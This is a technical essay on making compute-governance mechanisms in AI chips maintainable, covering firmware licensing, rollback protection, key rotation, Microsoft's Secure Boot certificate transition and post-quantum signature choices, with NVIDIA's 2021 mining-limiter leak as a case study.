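In 2021 NVIDIA lost control of a restriction on its own products through a single bad release. People were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they could earn by doing computation, and gamers couldn't get any. NVIDIA responded through the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the card. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by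 about half.

The card went on sale on 25 February. Within a month NVIDIA had released a driver for developers and Windows testers, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. NVIDIA said it had included internal development code by accident. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the limiter relied on signature checks to keep out modified drivers, and this driver passed them because NVIDIA had signed it.

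NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already on other websites, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. They had a good reason never to update, because an unrestricted card could earn around $5 a day, Smith reports.

The damage was smaller than it could have been. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks apparently still worked.

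NVIDIA fixed the flaw in a new driver, 466.27, which it required for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. Those cards could not use the flawed driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. They had a different device ID, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Upgraded GeForce RTX Anti-Crypto Mining Limiter Coming In Mid-May* reports, so the old driver couldn't simply unlock them. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the flawed driver. Although the mistake was entirely in software, it was effectively permanent for those earlier cards because NVIDIA had no way to block the driver on them.

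Rollback protection needs a separate security version number that goes up with every security repair, regardless of the release number. NVIDIA released the repaired driver, 466.27, after the flawed 470.05, but it had a lower number because the company was developing several driver branches in parallel. A rollback counter that compared release numbers would have treated the flawed driver as newer and allowed it to be installed.

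The improved limiter lasted longer, but it also failed. In May 2022 the mining-software company NiceHash said it could fully unlock the limiter on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a full bypass took a year.

Petrie thinks offline licensing is probably simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. That removes one source of mistakes, but a manufacturer could still repeat the mistake of March 2021 by signing and publishing the wrong version of its licensing firmware.

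### Reporting a version and requiring one

An owner's refusal to update matters less when the chip only has to report to a verifier. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for attestation, because each report specifies which set of guarantees it covers. If release 5 has a bug, the verifier stops accepting reports from it, and any owner who wants a credible report has to install release 6, which fixes it. This works as long as the bug doesn't expose the device key or let the chip misreport its version.

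Enforcement is harder, because the owner may not care about the report. The regulator can't rely on sending a command to stop, since the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to shut off a chip is to make its operation depend on a permission that expires.

The same permission can force an update. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence states the lowest firmware version that the regulator accepts. The guarantee processor blocks the AI chip if the chip has run too long without a new licence or if its firmware is older than that version. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposes a security module that works in much the same way, and argues that users would have "no choice but to update" if someone found a vulnerability.

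A minimum-version licence still needs the rollback counter. The licence gets the owner to upgrade from release 5 to release 6, but without the counter the owner could later reinstall release 5 and run it with an older, unused licence.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest giving the rules themselves a fixed lifespan. When they expire, the device stops or falls back to a small set of permitted uses. This puts a similar deadline on every device without anyone having to decide on each one.

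Owners of chips that don't yet have licensing firmware can refuse the update that would install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and that manufacturers could tie the warranty to it. These measures would work on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but a smuggler who already has the chips needs neither approval nor a warranty. Firmware licensing would therefore mostly restrict chips that leave the factory with it installed.

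### How long a flaw stays open

Minimum-version licences put a limit on how long an owner can put off a repair. Suppose the manufacturer needs *R* days to write and publish a repair, and every licence issued from that day on requires it. Each licence lasts *L* days, and renewals are evenly spread over time. When the repair comes out, a given chip has somewhere between 0 and *L* days left on its licence, or *L*/2 on average. If owners wait as long as they can, the flaw stays open for:

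average exposure = *R* + *L*/2

longest exposure = *R* + *L*

With a repair time of 30 days, this gives:

| Licence length | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 75 days | 120 days | About 20 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | About 61 |
| 1 day | 30.5 days | 31 days | 1,825 |

Shortening licences from 90 days to 30 halves the longest exposure. Shortening them further to one day saves only another 29 days, because writing the repair still takes 30 days, and it requires 30 times as many licences. A manufacturer with 30-day licences that wants to shorten the exposure further would do better to write repairs faster.

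For a regulator, the number of chips still exposed may matter more than the average. If a million chips have 90-day licences, about 667,000 of them could still be running the flawed firmware 30 days after the repair comes out.

The calculation starts on the day the manufacturer learns of the flaw, but evaders may have known about it for longer. It also assumes that the licence check works. If the bug lets a chip run without a valid licence, the owner never has to renew or install the new minimum version, so the exposure has no upper limit. A bug in the code that estimates location is therefore much less serious than one in the code that checks licences, even if the two are equally easy to correct. The licence check should be small and receive most of the testing.

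### Stockpiles and the cost of frequent renewal

The limit also fails if owners can save up licences. If an owner has three unused 90-day licences that accept the old firmware when the repair comes out, the longest exposure rises from 120 days to 390. Petrie would like chips to store several licences so that legitimate work isn't interrupted, but this also lets owners stockpile them. The proposed remedy is for regulators to ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

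If a licence is measured in clock cycles, an operator can also leave a chip idle to save its allowance for later, as Petrie and Aarne point out. They suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. A secure real-time clock would stop operators from saving their allowance this way, because time passes whether or not the chip is working.

Petrie describes another arrangement for chips without spare secure memory. At startup, the chip generates a request containing random data, and it runs only with a licence issued for that request. This is meant to stop owners from using a licence twice, but it should also make stockpiling harder, since nobody can issue the licence before the chip generates the request. The regulator would still have to reject new requests from chips that could not yet have used up their last allowance.

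Licence requests and usage reports have to leave the building. Some operators keep their machines off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest that they receive licences through a data diode, a link that lets data travel in one direction only, so that nothing can leak out. But the regulator would then receive no requests or usage reports and would have to issue licences in advance. As a result, the most secretive operators would have the kind of licence that is easiest to stockpile. Staff could carry requests out by hand every three months, but doing so every day would be tiresome.

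The number of licences is a small problem for connected data centres, because software could handle nearly all of the renewals. An operator with 100,000 chips would need about 400,000 licences a year if each lasted 90 days, 1.2 million at 30 days, or 36.5 million at one day. Outages are a bigger problem, because if the regulator's server fails for two days, chips on daily licences stop, while most chips on 90-day licences are unaffected. Every forced update also requires the operator to test new firmware and restart machines on the regulator's schedule.

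On existing chips, fuse space may limit how often licences can be issued before cost does. If each used licence takes up one fuse bit, 90-day licences need about 20 bits over five years and daily licences need 1,825. Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds are free, and the rollback counter may draw on the same supply. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, so weekly restarts alone would use 260 licences in five years. Petrie suggests making each licence larger, but that lengthens the exposure to any flaw. A shortage of fuses may therefore limit how quickly a regulator can force a repair on chips already sold, unless the chip makes a fresh request for each licence.

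Petrie and colleagues propose an adjustable update interval, which the authorities could shorten when necessary. This would help more with the next flaw than with the current one, because a chip receives the shorter interval only with its next update or licence.

### Rules fixed on purpose

With updatable firmware, whoever can sign a release can also remove the restriction, as NVIDIA did by accident. Fixed circuits don't have this risk. A designer who worries more about bad updates than about permanent bugs may prefer a mechanism that nobody can update.

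In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the licence check into the chip's circuits. Each copy, called a security block, controls a simple operation the chip can't work without, such as sending data left or right. The block generates a random number, accepts only a licence signed for that number, and stops the operation when the licence's allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

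The main argument for this design is the number of blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, whereas firmware licensing can fail at a single point. The regulator's public key is built into the wiring. Petrie prefers this to writing the key in after manufacture, when someone could set it wrongly by accident or on purpose. In the main version, the blocks hold no secrets for an attacker to extract. The design also avoids the risk of a bad firmware release because it doesn't use releases.

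The drawback is that every mistake is permanent. If all the blocks share one design, an error in that design is present in every block of every chip. Petrie suggests combining several kinds of block that use different cryptographic algorithms, along with some that use no cryptography, so that no single flaw unlocks the whole chip. One variant counts used licences in antifuses, which start disconnected and can be connected once, instead of using random numbers. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. A new chip can be designed with that many, but firmware on an existing chip can use only the antifuses left over.

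Using a variety of block designs protects against flaws that let an owner use the chip without a licence, but it may make the opposite kind of flaw more likely. If one kind of block wrongly rejects valid licences, the operations it controls stop and the chip becomes useless, even if the other blocks work. Each additional design adds another chance of such a flaw, which no update could fix.

Fixed circuits therefore suit a rule that is simple and unlikely to change, such as "no valid licence, no computation", rather than a threshold for training compute. The two approaches could also work together. In the 2024 paper, Petrie proposes starting with firmware licensing and moving to a hardware version in later chips, with licences in the same format. If those licences also stated a minimum firmware version, the fixed circuits would require owners to renew them, and the rules that need revising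 could stay in firmware. A firmware bug would then no longer let an owner escape the licence check altogether.

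## Replacing keys on deployed chips

Licensing in firmware and licensing in fixed circuits share a weakness, which is that both accept anything with a valid signature from the right key. If someone steals the private half of that key, the chip will accept forgeries even if all its code is correct. The repair is key rotation, which means replacing a cryptographic key with a new one while keeping the same algorithm. (It doesn't help if the algorithm itself is broken, because a new key would be just as weak.)

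### What a thief could do with each key

Four kinds of key matter here, and the damage from a theft depends heavily on which one it is.

| Key | What a thief could do | Where the two halves are | Remote replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Make modified firmware that every chip of that design accepts | Private half with the manufacturer; hash of the public half in the chip's fuses | Yes, if the fuses hold a spare |
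| Regulator's licence key | Write licences for any chip | Private half with the regulator; public half in the firmware or the circuits | By firmware update, but not if the key is in the circuits |
| Device key | Sign false reports in the name of one chip | Private half on the chip; public half with the manufacturer | Only if the chip can derive a new key from a secret that is still safe |
| Certifying authority's key | Pass off any key as that of a genuine chip | Private half with the manufacturer; public half in the verifier's software | Yes, but every chip needs a new certificate |

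A stolen device key is enough to defeat a location check. A smuggler could send the chip abroad and leave a small program in the approved data centre, which would sign replies to the verifier with the stolen key. Hiding a thousand chips this way takes a thousand stolen device keys, but a smuggler who steals just the certifying authority's key can create new keys and certify each as belonging to a real chip.

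The manufacturer can recover from that second theft without touching the chips if it has kept a list of every chip's public key, an arrangement Petrie describes. It could then certify all of those keys again under a new authority key, and the verifier could reject any key that isn't on the list.

A stolen licence key is harder to deal with. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it. But an owner who has the stolen private key can avoid that update indefinitely by writing their own licences with any minimum firmware version. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators so that one stolen key isn't enough. In the off-switch design, the regulator's key is built into the wiring, so a theft would create a permanent flaw.

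Petrie also warns that an attacker might not need to steal the firmware-signing key, since an employee of the manufacturer could create a modified version of the firmware or add a backdoor. A new key would block the bad firmware on chips that stop accepting the old key, but it wouldn't stop the same employee from signing more.

### Spare keys in the fuses

In the simplest version of secure boot, the fuses hold the hash of one signing key. A designer can make that key replaceable by burning in the hashes of several keys at the factory and giving each one a revocation bit, a single fuse that is burned to retire the key. The boot ROM accepts a key only if its hash matches one in the fuses and that hash's revocation bit is unburned. Four 256-bit hashes take 1,024 fuses, plus four for the revocation bits, and allow three replacements.

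The designer could instead leave fuses blank and burn in the hash of a new key when one is needed. Nobody then has to keep spare private keys safe for years. But the chip needs a way to verify that a new hash is legitimate. If it relies on a signature from the current key, a thief who has that key can install the hash of their own key. Burning in the hashes of spare keys at the factory avoids this problem, as long as the manufacturer stores the spare private keys well away from the working one.

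Chips already sold may not have room for either arrangement. Petrie guesses that they have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which would be enough for some revocation bits but perhaps not for a single new hash. The H100 may not need the space, because NVIDIA seems to have some way to retire a signing key on those chips already. NVIDIA's product brief, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among the functions of the device that checks the GPU's firmware at start-up.

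A chip has to install firmware signed with the new key before it burns the old key's revocation bit. If it burns the bit first, it will reject its own firmware at the next start.

Fuses are too scarce for routine key replacements, but a manufacturer can save them by using two levels of key. A long-lived root key stays on a machine with no network connection and signs only certificates for short-lived working keys, which sign the firmware. The fuses hold only the root key's hash, and each firmware file comes with the certificate of the working key that signed it. The boot ROM checks the certificate against the root key, then the firmware against the working key.

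If a working key leaks, the manufacturer uses the root key to certify a new one. The chip must also stop accepting the leaked key, but it can't enforce an expiry date without a trustworthy clock. The designer can put a version number in each certificate and have the chip reject any certificate whose number is below a counter, as rollback protection does for firmware. Each replacement then advances the counter by one step and uses none of the spare hashes, which remain available in case the root key itself leaks.

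### Signing with two keys during the changeover

Owners update their devices at different times, so for a while some devices accept only the old key. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes how the company's tools handle this for network adapters. An adapter's current firmware activates a new release only if the release is signed with a key that the firmware recognises. The tools can sign one release with both a 2,048-bit key and a 4,096-bit key. Adapters whose firmware supports only the shorter key can then install the same release as those that support the longer one.

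Each release also carries a set of eight public keys, so an update can change which keys the adapter will accept next time. A manufacturer could use these features to replace a key as follows:

1. It publishes a transitional release, signed with both keys, which contains the new public key.
2. Owners install it when convenient.
3. It publishes a release that no longer accepts the old key, and from then on signs only with the new one.

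An adapter that sat in a storeroom throughout the key change will reject the release in step 3, because its firmware does not contain the new key. It has to install the transitional release first, so the manufacturer must keep that release available for as long as adapters from old stock might still be put into use.

Signing firmware with both the old and new keys works well for a planned key change but much less well after a key is stolen. While a device accepts either key, a thief with the old one can still sign firmware for it. If the overlap lasts a year so that honest owners have time to update, the thief can keep doing this throughout that year.

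The adapters also have an option between blocking old versions and retiring a key. Each release can include a list of forbidden versions that the running firmware will not install. NVIDIA's sample file has room for 32 versions. Such a list could have blocked the flawed mining driver of 2021, which a simple version counter would have let through. But the list is delivered in a firmware release, so it doesn't reach owners who never update.

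### Device keys that change with the firmware

A device key poses a different problem, because its private half is on the chip and the manufacturer can't simply send a new secret over a network that the owner controls. One solution is for the chip to compute its key at every start from a permanent secret and the firmware it is about to run. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, works this way. If *U* is a secret unique to the chip, stored in its fuses, and *F* is the first piece of replaceable firmware, the boot ROM computes

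*D* = *f*(*U*, *H*(*F*))

where *H* is a hash function and *f* is a one-way function, which nobody can practically run backwards to recover *U*. The boot ROM then blocks all access to *U* until the next restart and hands *D* to the firmware, which derives its keys from it.

Suppose a bug in the firmware lets an attacker read *D*. The manufacturer's repaired firmware has a different hash, so a chip running it computes a different *D* and different keys. The attacker can't compute the new *D* without *U*, which the buggy firmware never had access to. A firmware repair can therefore also replace a leaked key.

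The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the new key belongs to a genuine chip. If the manufacturer has kept a copy of *U*, it can compute each chip's new key and certify it in advance. But this requires a database of every chip's secret, which would be extremely valuable to a thief. Another option is to split the firmware into two layers. A small first layer, which rarely changes, holds a lasting identity key and certifies a fresh key for the larger layer above it. This doesn't require a database, but it only works for bugs in the upper layer.

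Intel's recovery procedure for SGX uses a version number in place of a hash. When Intel repairs a security flaw in the processor's microcode, it raises the security version number. The processor derives new keys from its fused secrets and the new number, and obtains a new certificate. Verifiers can then tell a repaired processor from one that still has the flaw.

A chain of hashes shows how a key can depend on a version in one direction only. Let the highest possible version be 100 and let the key for version *v* be the secret after 100 − *v* rounds of hashing:

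*K*<sub>*v*</sub> = *H*<sup>100 − *v*</sup>(*U*)

Version 5 receives the secret hashed 95 times as its key, and version 6 receives it hashed 94 times. Version 6 firmware can hash its key once more to obtain the version 5 key, which is useful for reading data saved before the update. Version 5 firmware would have to reverse the hash to obtain the version 6 key. An attacker who breaks version 5 therefore learns the keys for version 5 and earlier versions, but not later ones. Reinstalling version 5 after the repair doesn't help the attacker, because the chip goes back to a key that the verifier now rejects.

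The two methods differ if someone also steals the firmware-signing key. With a version-based key, the thief can label malicious firmware as version 6 and receive the genuine version 6 key. With DICE, the malicious firmware has a different hash, so it gets a key that nobody has certified. But any change to the first piece of firmware, even a harmless one, also produces a new key that needs a certificate.

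Neither method helps if *U* itself leaks. The attacker can hash each new firmware release and compute the matching key as easily as the chip does. A flaw in the boot ROM, which handles *U*, can expose it, and so can a physical attack on the fuses. The manufacturer can then only tell verifiers to stop accepting that chip's reports.

### Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 certificates

Microsoft's replacement of the Secure Boot certificates on Windows PCs is probably the best test so far of key rotation on hardware in use. Maruccia reports in *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years* that the company calls it one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem.

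Microsoft (2025) describes the hierarchy of keys that PCs use. The platform key is at the top and usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer. The key exchange keys are below it, and one of them belongs to Microsoft. Anyone who holds a key exchange key can change two lists in the PC's firmware. One contains certificates whose signed code may run at start-up, and the other contains code and certificates that the PC must reject.

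All Windows PCs with Secure Boot had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Windows introduced the feature. Microsoft warns that any Windows device made since 2012 may have the expiring versions. The certificate for Microsoft's key exchange key expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' start-up code on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. In the replacements, which date from 2023, Microsoft split the certificate for other companies' code in two, so that a PC can accept start-up code for add-on hardware without also accepting other companies' boot loaders.

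On most PCs, the change needs no action from the owner. Once Microsoft marks a device as ready, a task that runs on it every 12 hours adds the new certificates in a fixed order, according to Microsoft's deployment guidance. Microsoft widened the rollout in stages. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* reports that the company was still adding groups of PCs on 8 September 2026 and hadn't published how many lacked the new certificates.

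The June dates passed without mass outages, according to the same report. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC that misses the change still starts and installs ordinary updates, but can't receive new protections for the start-up process. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reports that the October date had the same effect. A Microsoft employee told administrators that the procedure for adding the new certificates stays the same after the old ones expire, so PCs can also catch up late.

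Some PCs still had serious trouble. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) collects complaints from a question-and-answer session that Microsoft held with PC makers on 15 July. One administrator, who managed more than 7,000 HP laptops, reported that forcing the new certificates onto them in tests triggered recovery mode in BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, which then requires a long recovery key. Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new certificates for start-up code but not the new key exchange key. These accounts come from people seeking help, so they don't show how common the failures were. HP acknowledged that the certificates might fail to apply on PCs with a faulty firmware update, according to Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs*.

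BitLocker releases its key only if the start-up measurements match earlier ones, so a change in those measurements can lock out the rightful owner. Microsoft (2026) says that PC firmware it can't control wrongly triggers some recovery prompts. AI chips could have a similar problem. A verifier that checks measurements against a list of approved values must add the new values before the keys change, or it will report legitimate chips as suspect.

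The update to the key exchange key also failed on some virtual machines (simulated computers running on a shared host) that used Microsoft's Hyper-V software, with a message that the storage was write-protected. Administrators had to install the fix on both the host and the virtual machine, according to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026).

On some PCs the old certificates are effectively a permanent flaw. HP removed several models from its list of supported devices after finding that their firmware storage had no room for the new certificates, according to a user complaint relayed by Windows Latest. One of the site's writers gave up on a desktop PC and replaced its motherboard. Microsoft (2026) says that only the PC's manufacturer can authorise root-level changes, and that the manufacturer may no longer support the model.

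An AI chip maker would have an easier time with testing than the whole PC industry, because it has far fewer designs. But it would still have to reserve storage for future keys before the first sale and remain willing to sign replacements for as long as anyone relies on the chip's reports.

### Revocation and owners who update late

The 2026 change went fairly smoothly because the old certificates only expired, and PCs still accept code that Microsoft signed with them before the deadline. This is convenient for owners, but it means that signed code with a known security flaw still runs. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft patched one such case involving 11 old shims, small programs that help other operating systems start under Secure Boot. Systems that enforced Secure Boot had still been accepting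 them.

Revocation closes such holes by making the PC reject everything signed with the old key. Microsoft has been preparing to do this since 2023 because of BlackLotus, malware that bypasses Secure Boot. It first tried to list the vulnerable versions of the Windows boot manager one by one, then decided that revoking the whole 2011 certificate would be more reliable, according to its *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023).

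The same guidance shows why the company has been slow to impose it. Once a PC has applied the revocation, the owner can't undo it while using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. Older recovery drives may no longer start the machine. If someone resets the Secure Boot settings to their defaults, the PC won't start until they run a repair program from a USB drive. Microsoft has made the steps depend on one another so that nobody can apply them in the wrong order. It has promised at least six months' notice before making revocation compulsory, but its schedule still lists the date as "to be announced".

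A stolen platform key would be worse, because its holder could authorise their own key exchange key and then change both lists. If several manufacturers used the same platform key, one theft would expose all their products, and each manufacturer would have to produce new firmware for each model. Maruccia counts PKfail, a vulnerability named after the platform key, among the significant security problems Secure Boot has had.

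Losing the key that protects the update path can also cut honest owners off from the repair. Microsoft plans to rotate the certificates behind Windows Update during 2027, and PCs that have missed key updates could stop receiving security fixes, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*.

An AI chip maker with a stolen signing key would face the same choice under more pressure. Suppose it has sold a million chips and publishes a replacement key, and each month half of the chips still on the old key switch to the new one. If verifiers and licence servers reject the old key after three months, they cut off 125,000 chips. Waiting until six months reduces that to about 16,000 but gives the thief three more months. Many of the late chips would belong to honest owners, such as operators with spares in storage or machines kept offline. A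 smuggler running forged firmware would never install the update that burns the revocation bit.

Within hours, a verifier can stop accepting reports that depend on the old key, and it can reverse that decision for an owner who turns out to be honest, whereas burning a fuse in the chip revokes the key permanently. The manufacturer could therefore have verifiers reject the old key at once but still let chips that update late install the transitional release. It would burn each chip's revocation bit only after that chip has started successfully with the new key.

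## Changing cryptographic algorithms on deployed chips

Key rotation doesn't help if the algorithm is broken. The chip needs a different algorithm, which it can get only if its designer planned for the change. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a deployed system without replacing the system.

The term "agility" comes from work on protocols, the rules by which two machines communicate. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) calls a protocol agile if it can easily move from one set of algorithms to a better one. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends the idea to hardware and firmware. It defines an agile system as one that can adopt new algorithms and stop using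 vulnerable ones without interrupting its work.

Retiring an old cryptographic algorithm tends to take much longer than adopting a new one. NIST standardised the encryption algorithm AES in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. In 2005 researchers showed that the hash function SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended, and NIST now recommends completing the move away from it by the end of 2030.

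When key rotation requires longer keys, a device needs the same preparation as for a change of algorithm. NIST raised the minimum key length for RSA, a signature algorithm, from 1,024 to 2,048 bits in 2013. Barker and colleagues note that many devices have a fixed RSA key length and that their owners have to replace them when the minimum rises.

### What a large quantum computer would break

Most signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves. Anyone can see the public key, but computing the private key from it means solving a mathematical problem that is far too hard for ordinary computers. For RSA, the problem is finding the two large primes whose product is part of the public key. A large enough quantum computer could solve both the RSA and elliptic-curve problems, but none that large exists yet.

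For AI chips, this would be like having every private key stolen at once. Without touching a chip, an attacker could compute the manufacturer's signing key from the public key that comes with each firmware file, and licence keys and device keys in the same way. Spare keys would stay secure slightly longer if the manufacturer had published only their hashes, because a hash doesn't reveal the public key. But each spare would become vulnerable with the first firmware file that used it.

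Encrypted data is at risk sooner than signatures, because an attacker can record it today and decrypt it years later. In the FlexHEG scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose for communication between chips, each guarantee processor creates a temporary key for its data and sends that key to the other processors, encrypted with their public keys. If those public keys use RSA or elliptic curves, someone who records the traffic could eventually read the data, including the model's weights. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while somebody still relies on the signature check, which for firmware is the whole working life of the chip.

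The next official date is 2031. Barker and colleagues report that NIST had long planned to require at least 128 bits of security by then, meaning the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps. NIST has since decided to disallow today's public-key algorithms at the 112-bit level in 2031, so that users can go directly to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, instead of changing twice. A 2,048-bit RSA key is at the 112-bit level. Longer RSA keys and stronger elliptic curves are above it but would not stop a quantum computer either.

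A chip sold in early 2027 would be about four years old at that point and might well still be in use. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to chip designs takes 1 to 4 years. By that estimate, a manufacturer starting in January 2027 would launch its first post-quantum chips between 2028 and 2031. NIST's rules bind US federal agencies rather than private data centres, but they strongly influence what chip makers build.

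### Why an update can't fix the first check

Changing the algorithm is easy in the verifier's software and usually possible in firmware. The problem is the boot ROM, which checks the first signature. Barker and colleagues use secure boot as their example of cryptography that nobody can update: the boot code contains both the public key and the program that checks signatures, so the algorithm has to remain secure for the life of the device.

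A manufacturer can add a signature check that uses a new algorithm to the firmware that runs after the ROM code. Espressif (2026), which makes chips for connected devices, built a prototype that does this. The ROM still checks an elliptic-curve signature, and the device then checks a second signature, made with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA, before it runs the main application. The second signature covers both the application and its elliptic-curve signature, so changing either one invalidates the ML-DSA signature.

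The weakness is that the ROM doesn't enforce the second check. An attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures could replace the first piece of firmware with a version that skips the ML-DSA check, and the ROM would accept it. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because the attacker can give the forged firmware any version number. The added check still protects against someone who can replace only the application, but an owner with the machine in their own building can probably replace the first piece of firmware too.

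Attestation may be easier than secure boot to protect against quantum computers. DICE derives its secrets using only hash functions and similar tools, which should withstand quantum attacks. New firmware could use its secret to create an ML-DSA device key, and the manufacturer could certify that key while elliptic-curve signatures are still trustworthy. Firmware with a forged signature would get a different secret, so it could not use the certified key.

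This recovery method works only for reporting. A chip that runs forged firmware can't produce a credible report, but it can keep computing in violation of its operating licence. A regulator could therefore recover from an outdated boot ROM if it wants to verify where chips are, but not if it relies on the chips to stop themselves.

Operating licences have the same problem as secure boot if the chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, as in the design O'Gara and colleagues describe. The regulator then can't switch to a longer key or a different kind of key unless the designer allowed for one.

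Designers also keep some algorithms in fixed circuits for speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast link to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits can do this work with less delay. Signature checks happen mostly at start-up, when a little extra time matters less, so designers can put most of them in firmware and keep only the first check in the ROM.

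Barker and colleagues point out that field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are an exception, because a manufacturer can reconfigure their circuits after sale. A designer could put the cryptography in an FPGA and replace the algorithms later. But something has to check that a new configuration is genuine, and if that check is in fixed circuits, then, like a boot ROM, it can't be changed after manufacture.

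### Three signature algorithms

The initial choice of algorithm matters more if it can't be changed later. The main candidates for firmware signatures are ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, and two post-quantum algorithms, ML-DSA and LMS. The sizes below come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust that supports all three.

| | ECDSA (P-384 curve) | LMS | ML-DSA-87 |
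|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 1,620 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Security depends on | Elliptic curves | A hash function | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
| Large quantum computer | Breaks it | No practical attack known | No practical attack known |
| Signatures per key | No practical limit | 32,768 | No practical limit |
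| Main concern | Quantum computers | Using a one-time key twice | Newer mathematics and newer code |

A signature from ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, is 48 times as long as an ECDSA signature. The smallest version has signatures of 2,420 bytes. An AI server can easily handle either size, but a chip may not if its designer reserved a fixed space for signatures. Barker and colleagues advise designers to plan for much larger keys and signatures than they use now. Otherwise, a chip could have the same problem as the PCs that had no room for Microsoft's new certificates.

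LMS, unusually, requires that the signer never use the same one-time key twice. A simple scheme for signing a single bit shows why. The signer picks two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, the signer reveals the first secret, and anyone can check it against the published hash. But if the signer then uses the same pair to sign a 1, both secrets are public and anyone can sign either value. LMS uses a more compact scheme for whole messages, but reusing a one-time key can still give an attacker enough information to forge a signature.

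One pair of secrets isn't much use alone, so LMS combines many one-time keys into a tree. It hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which is the public key. Each signature includes the hashes the verifier needs to recompute the path from its one-time key to the top. In Caliptra, the path takes 360 bytes, or 15 hashes of 24 bytes each, so the tree has 15 levels and 2^15 = 32,768 one-time keys.

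That is enough for firmware, since a manufacturer that signed one release a day would need almost 90 years to use up the one-time keys. The difficulty is keeping track of which keys have been used. If a signing machine fails and its operator restores last week's backup, the machine may reuse this week's keys. Poschmann, in slides for the cryptography company PQShield, says that the rules don't allow backups of an LMS key, and that no practical hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them) supports LMS. PQShield sells post-quantum products, so it has a commercial interest in the difficulties of secure boot. But a manufacturer that can't back up its key needs spares, and Caliptra has room for 32 LMS keys, compared with four each for ECDSA and ML-DSA.

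LMS is a poor choice for attestation. The chip would have to keep count of the one-time keys it had used, in memory that its owner couldn't reset, and if it signed a report every hour, it would run out of them in under four years. Caliptra's ROM can create ML-DSA keys and sign with them, but its specification lists no such functions for LMS.

LMS has a strong advantage for the boot ROM because its security depends mainly on a hash function, which secure boot needs anyway. Poschmann also argues that it makes sense to put more mature algorithms, such as LMS and its close relative XMSS, in ROM because nobody can change the code there after manufacture. A third hash-based algorithm, SLH-DSA, removes the need to keep count of signatures, but according to Poschmann, US government systems are not allowed to use it. An IETF draft on small cryptographic devices covers SLH-DSA alongside ML-DSA, LMS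 and XMSS.

### Requiring two signatures

A designer who isn't sure which algorithm will last can require two signatures of different types on every firmware file, which Barker and colleagues call a hybrid. An attacker then has to break both algorithms. For example, pairing ECDSA with LMS or ML-DSA still protects the chip if a quantum computer breaks ECDSA. The ECDSA signature, in turn, protects the chip if somebody finds a mathematical flaw in ML-DSA before large quantum computers exist.

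If a device accepts either signature, as it does during a key changeover, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

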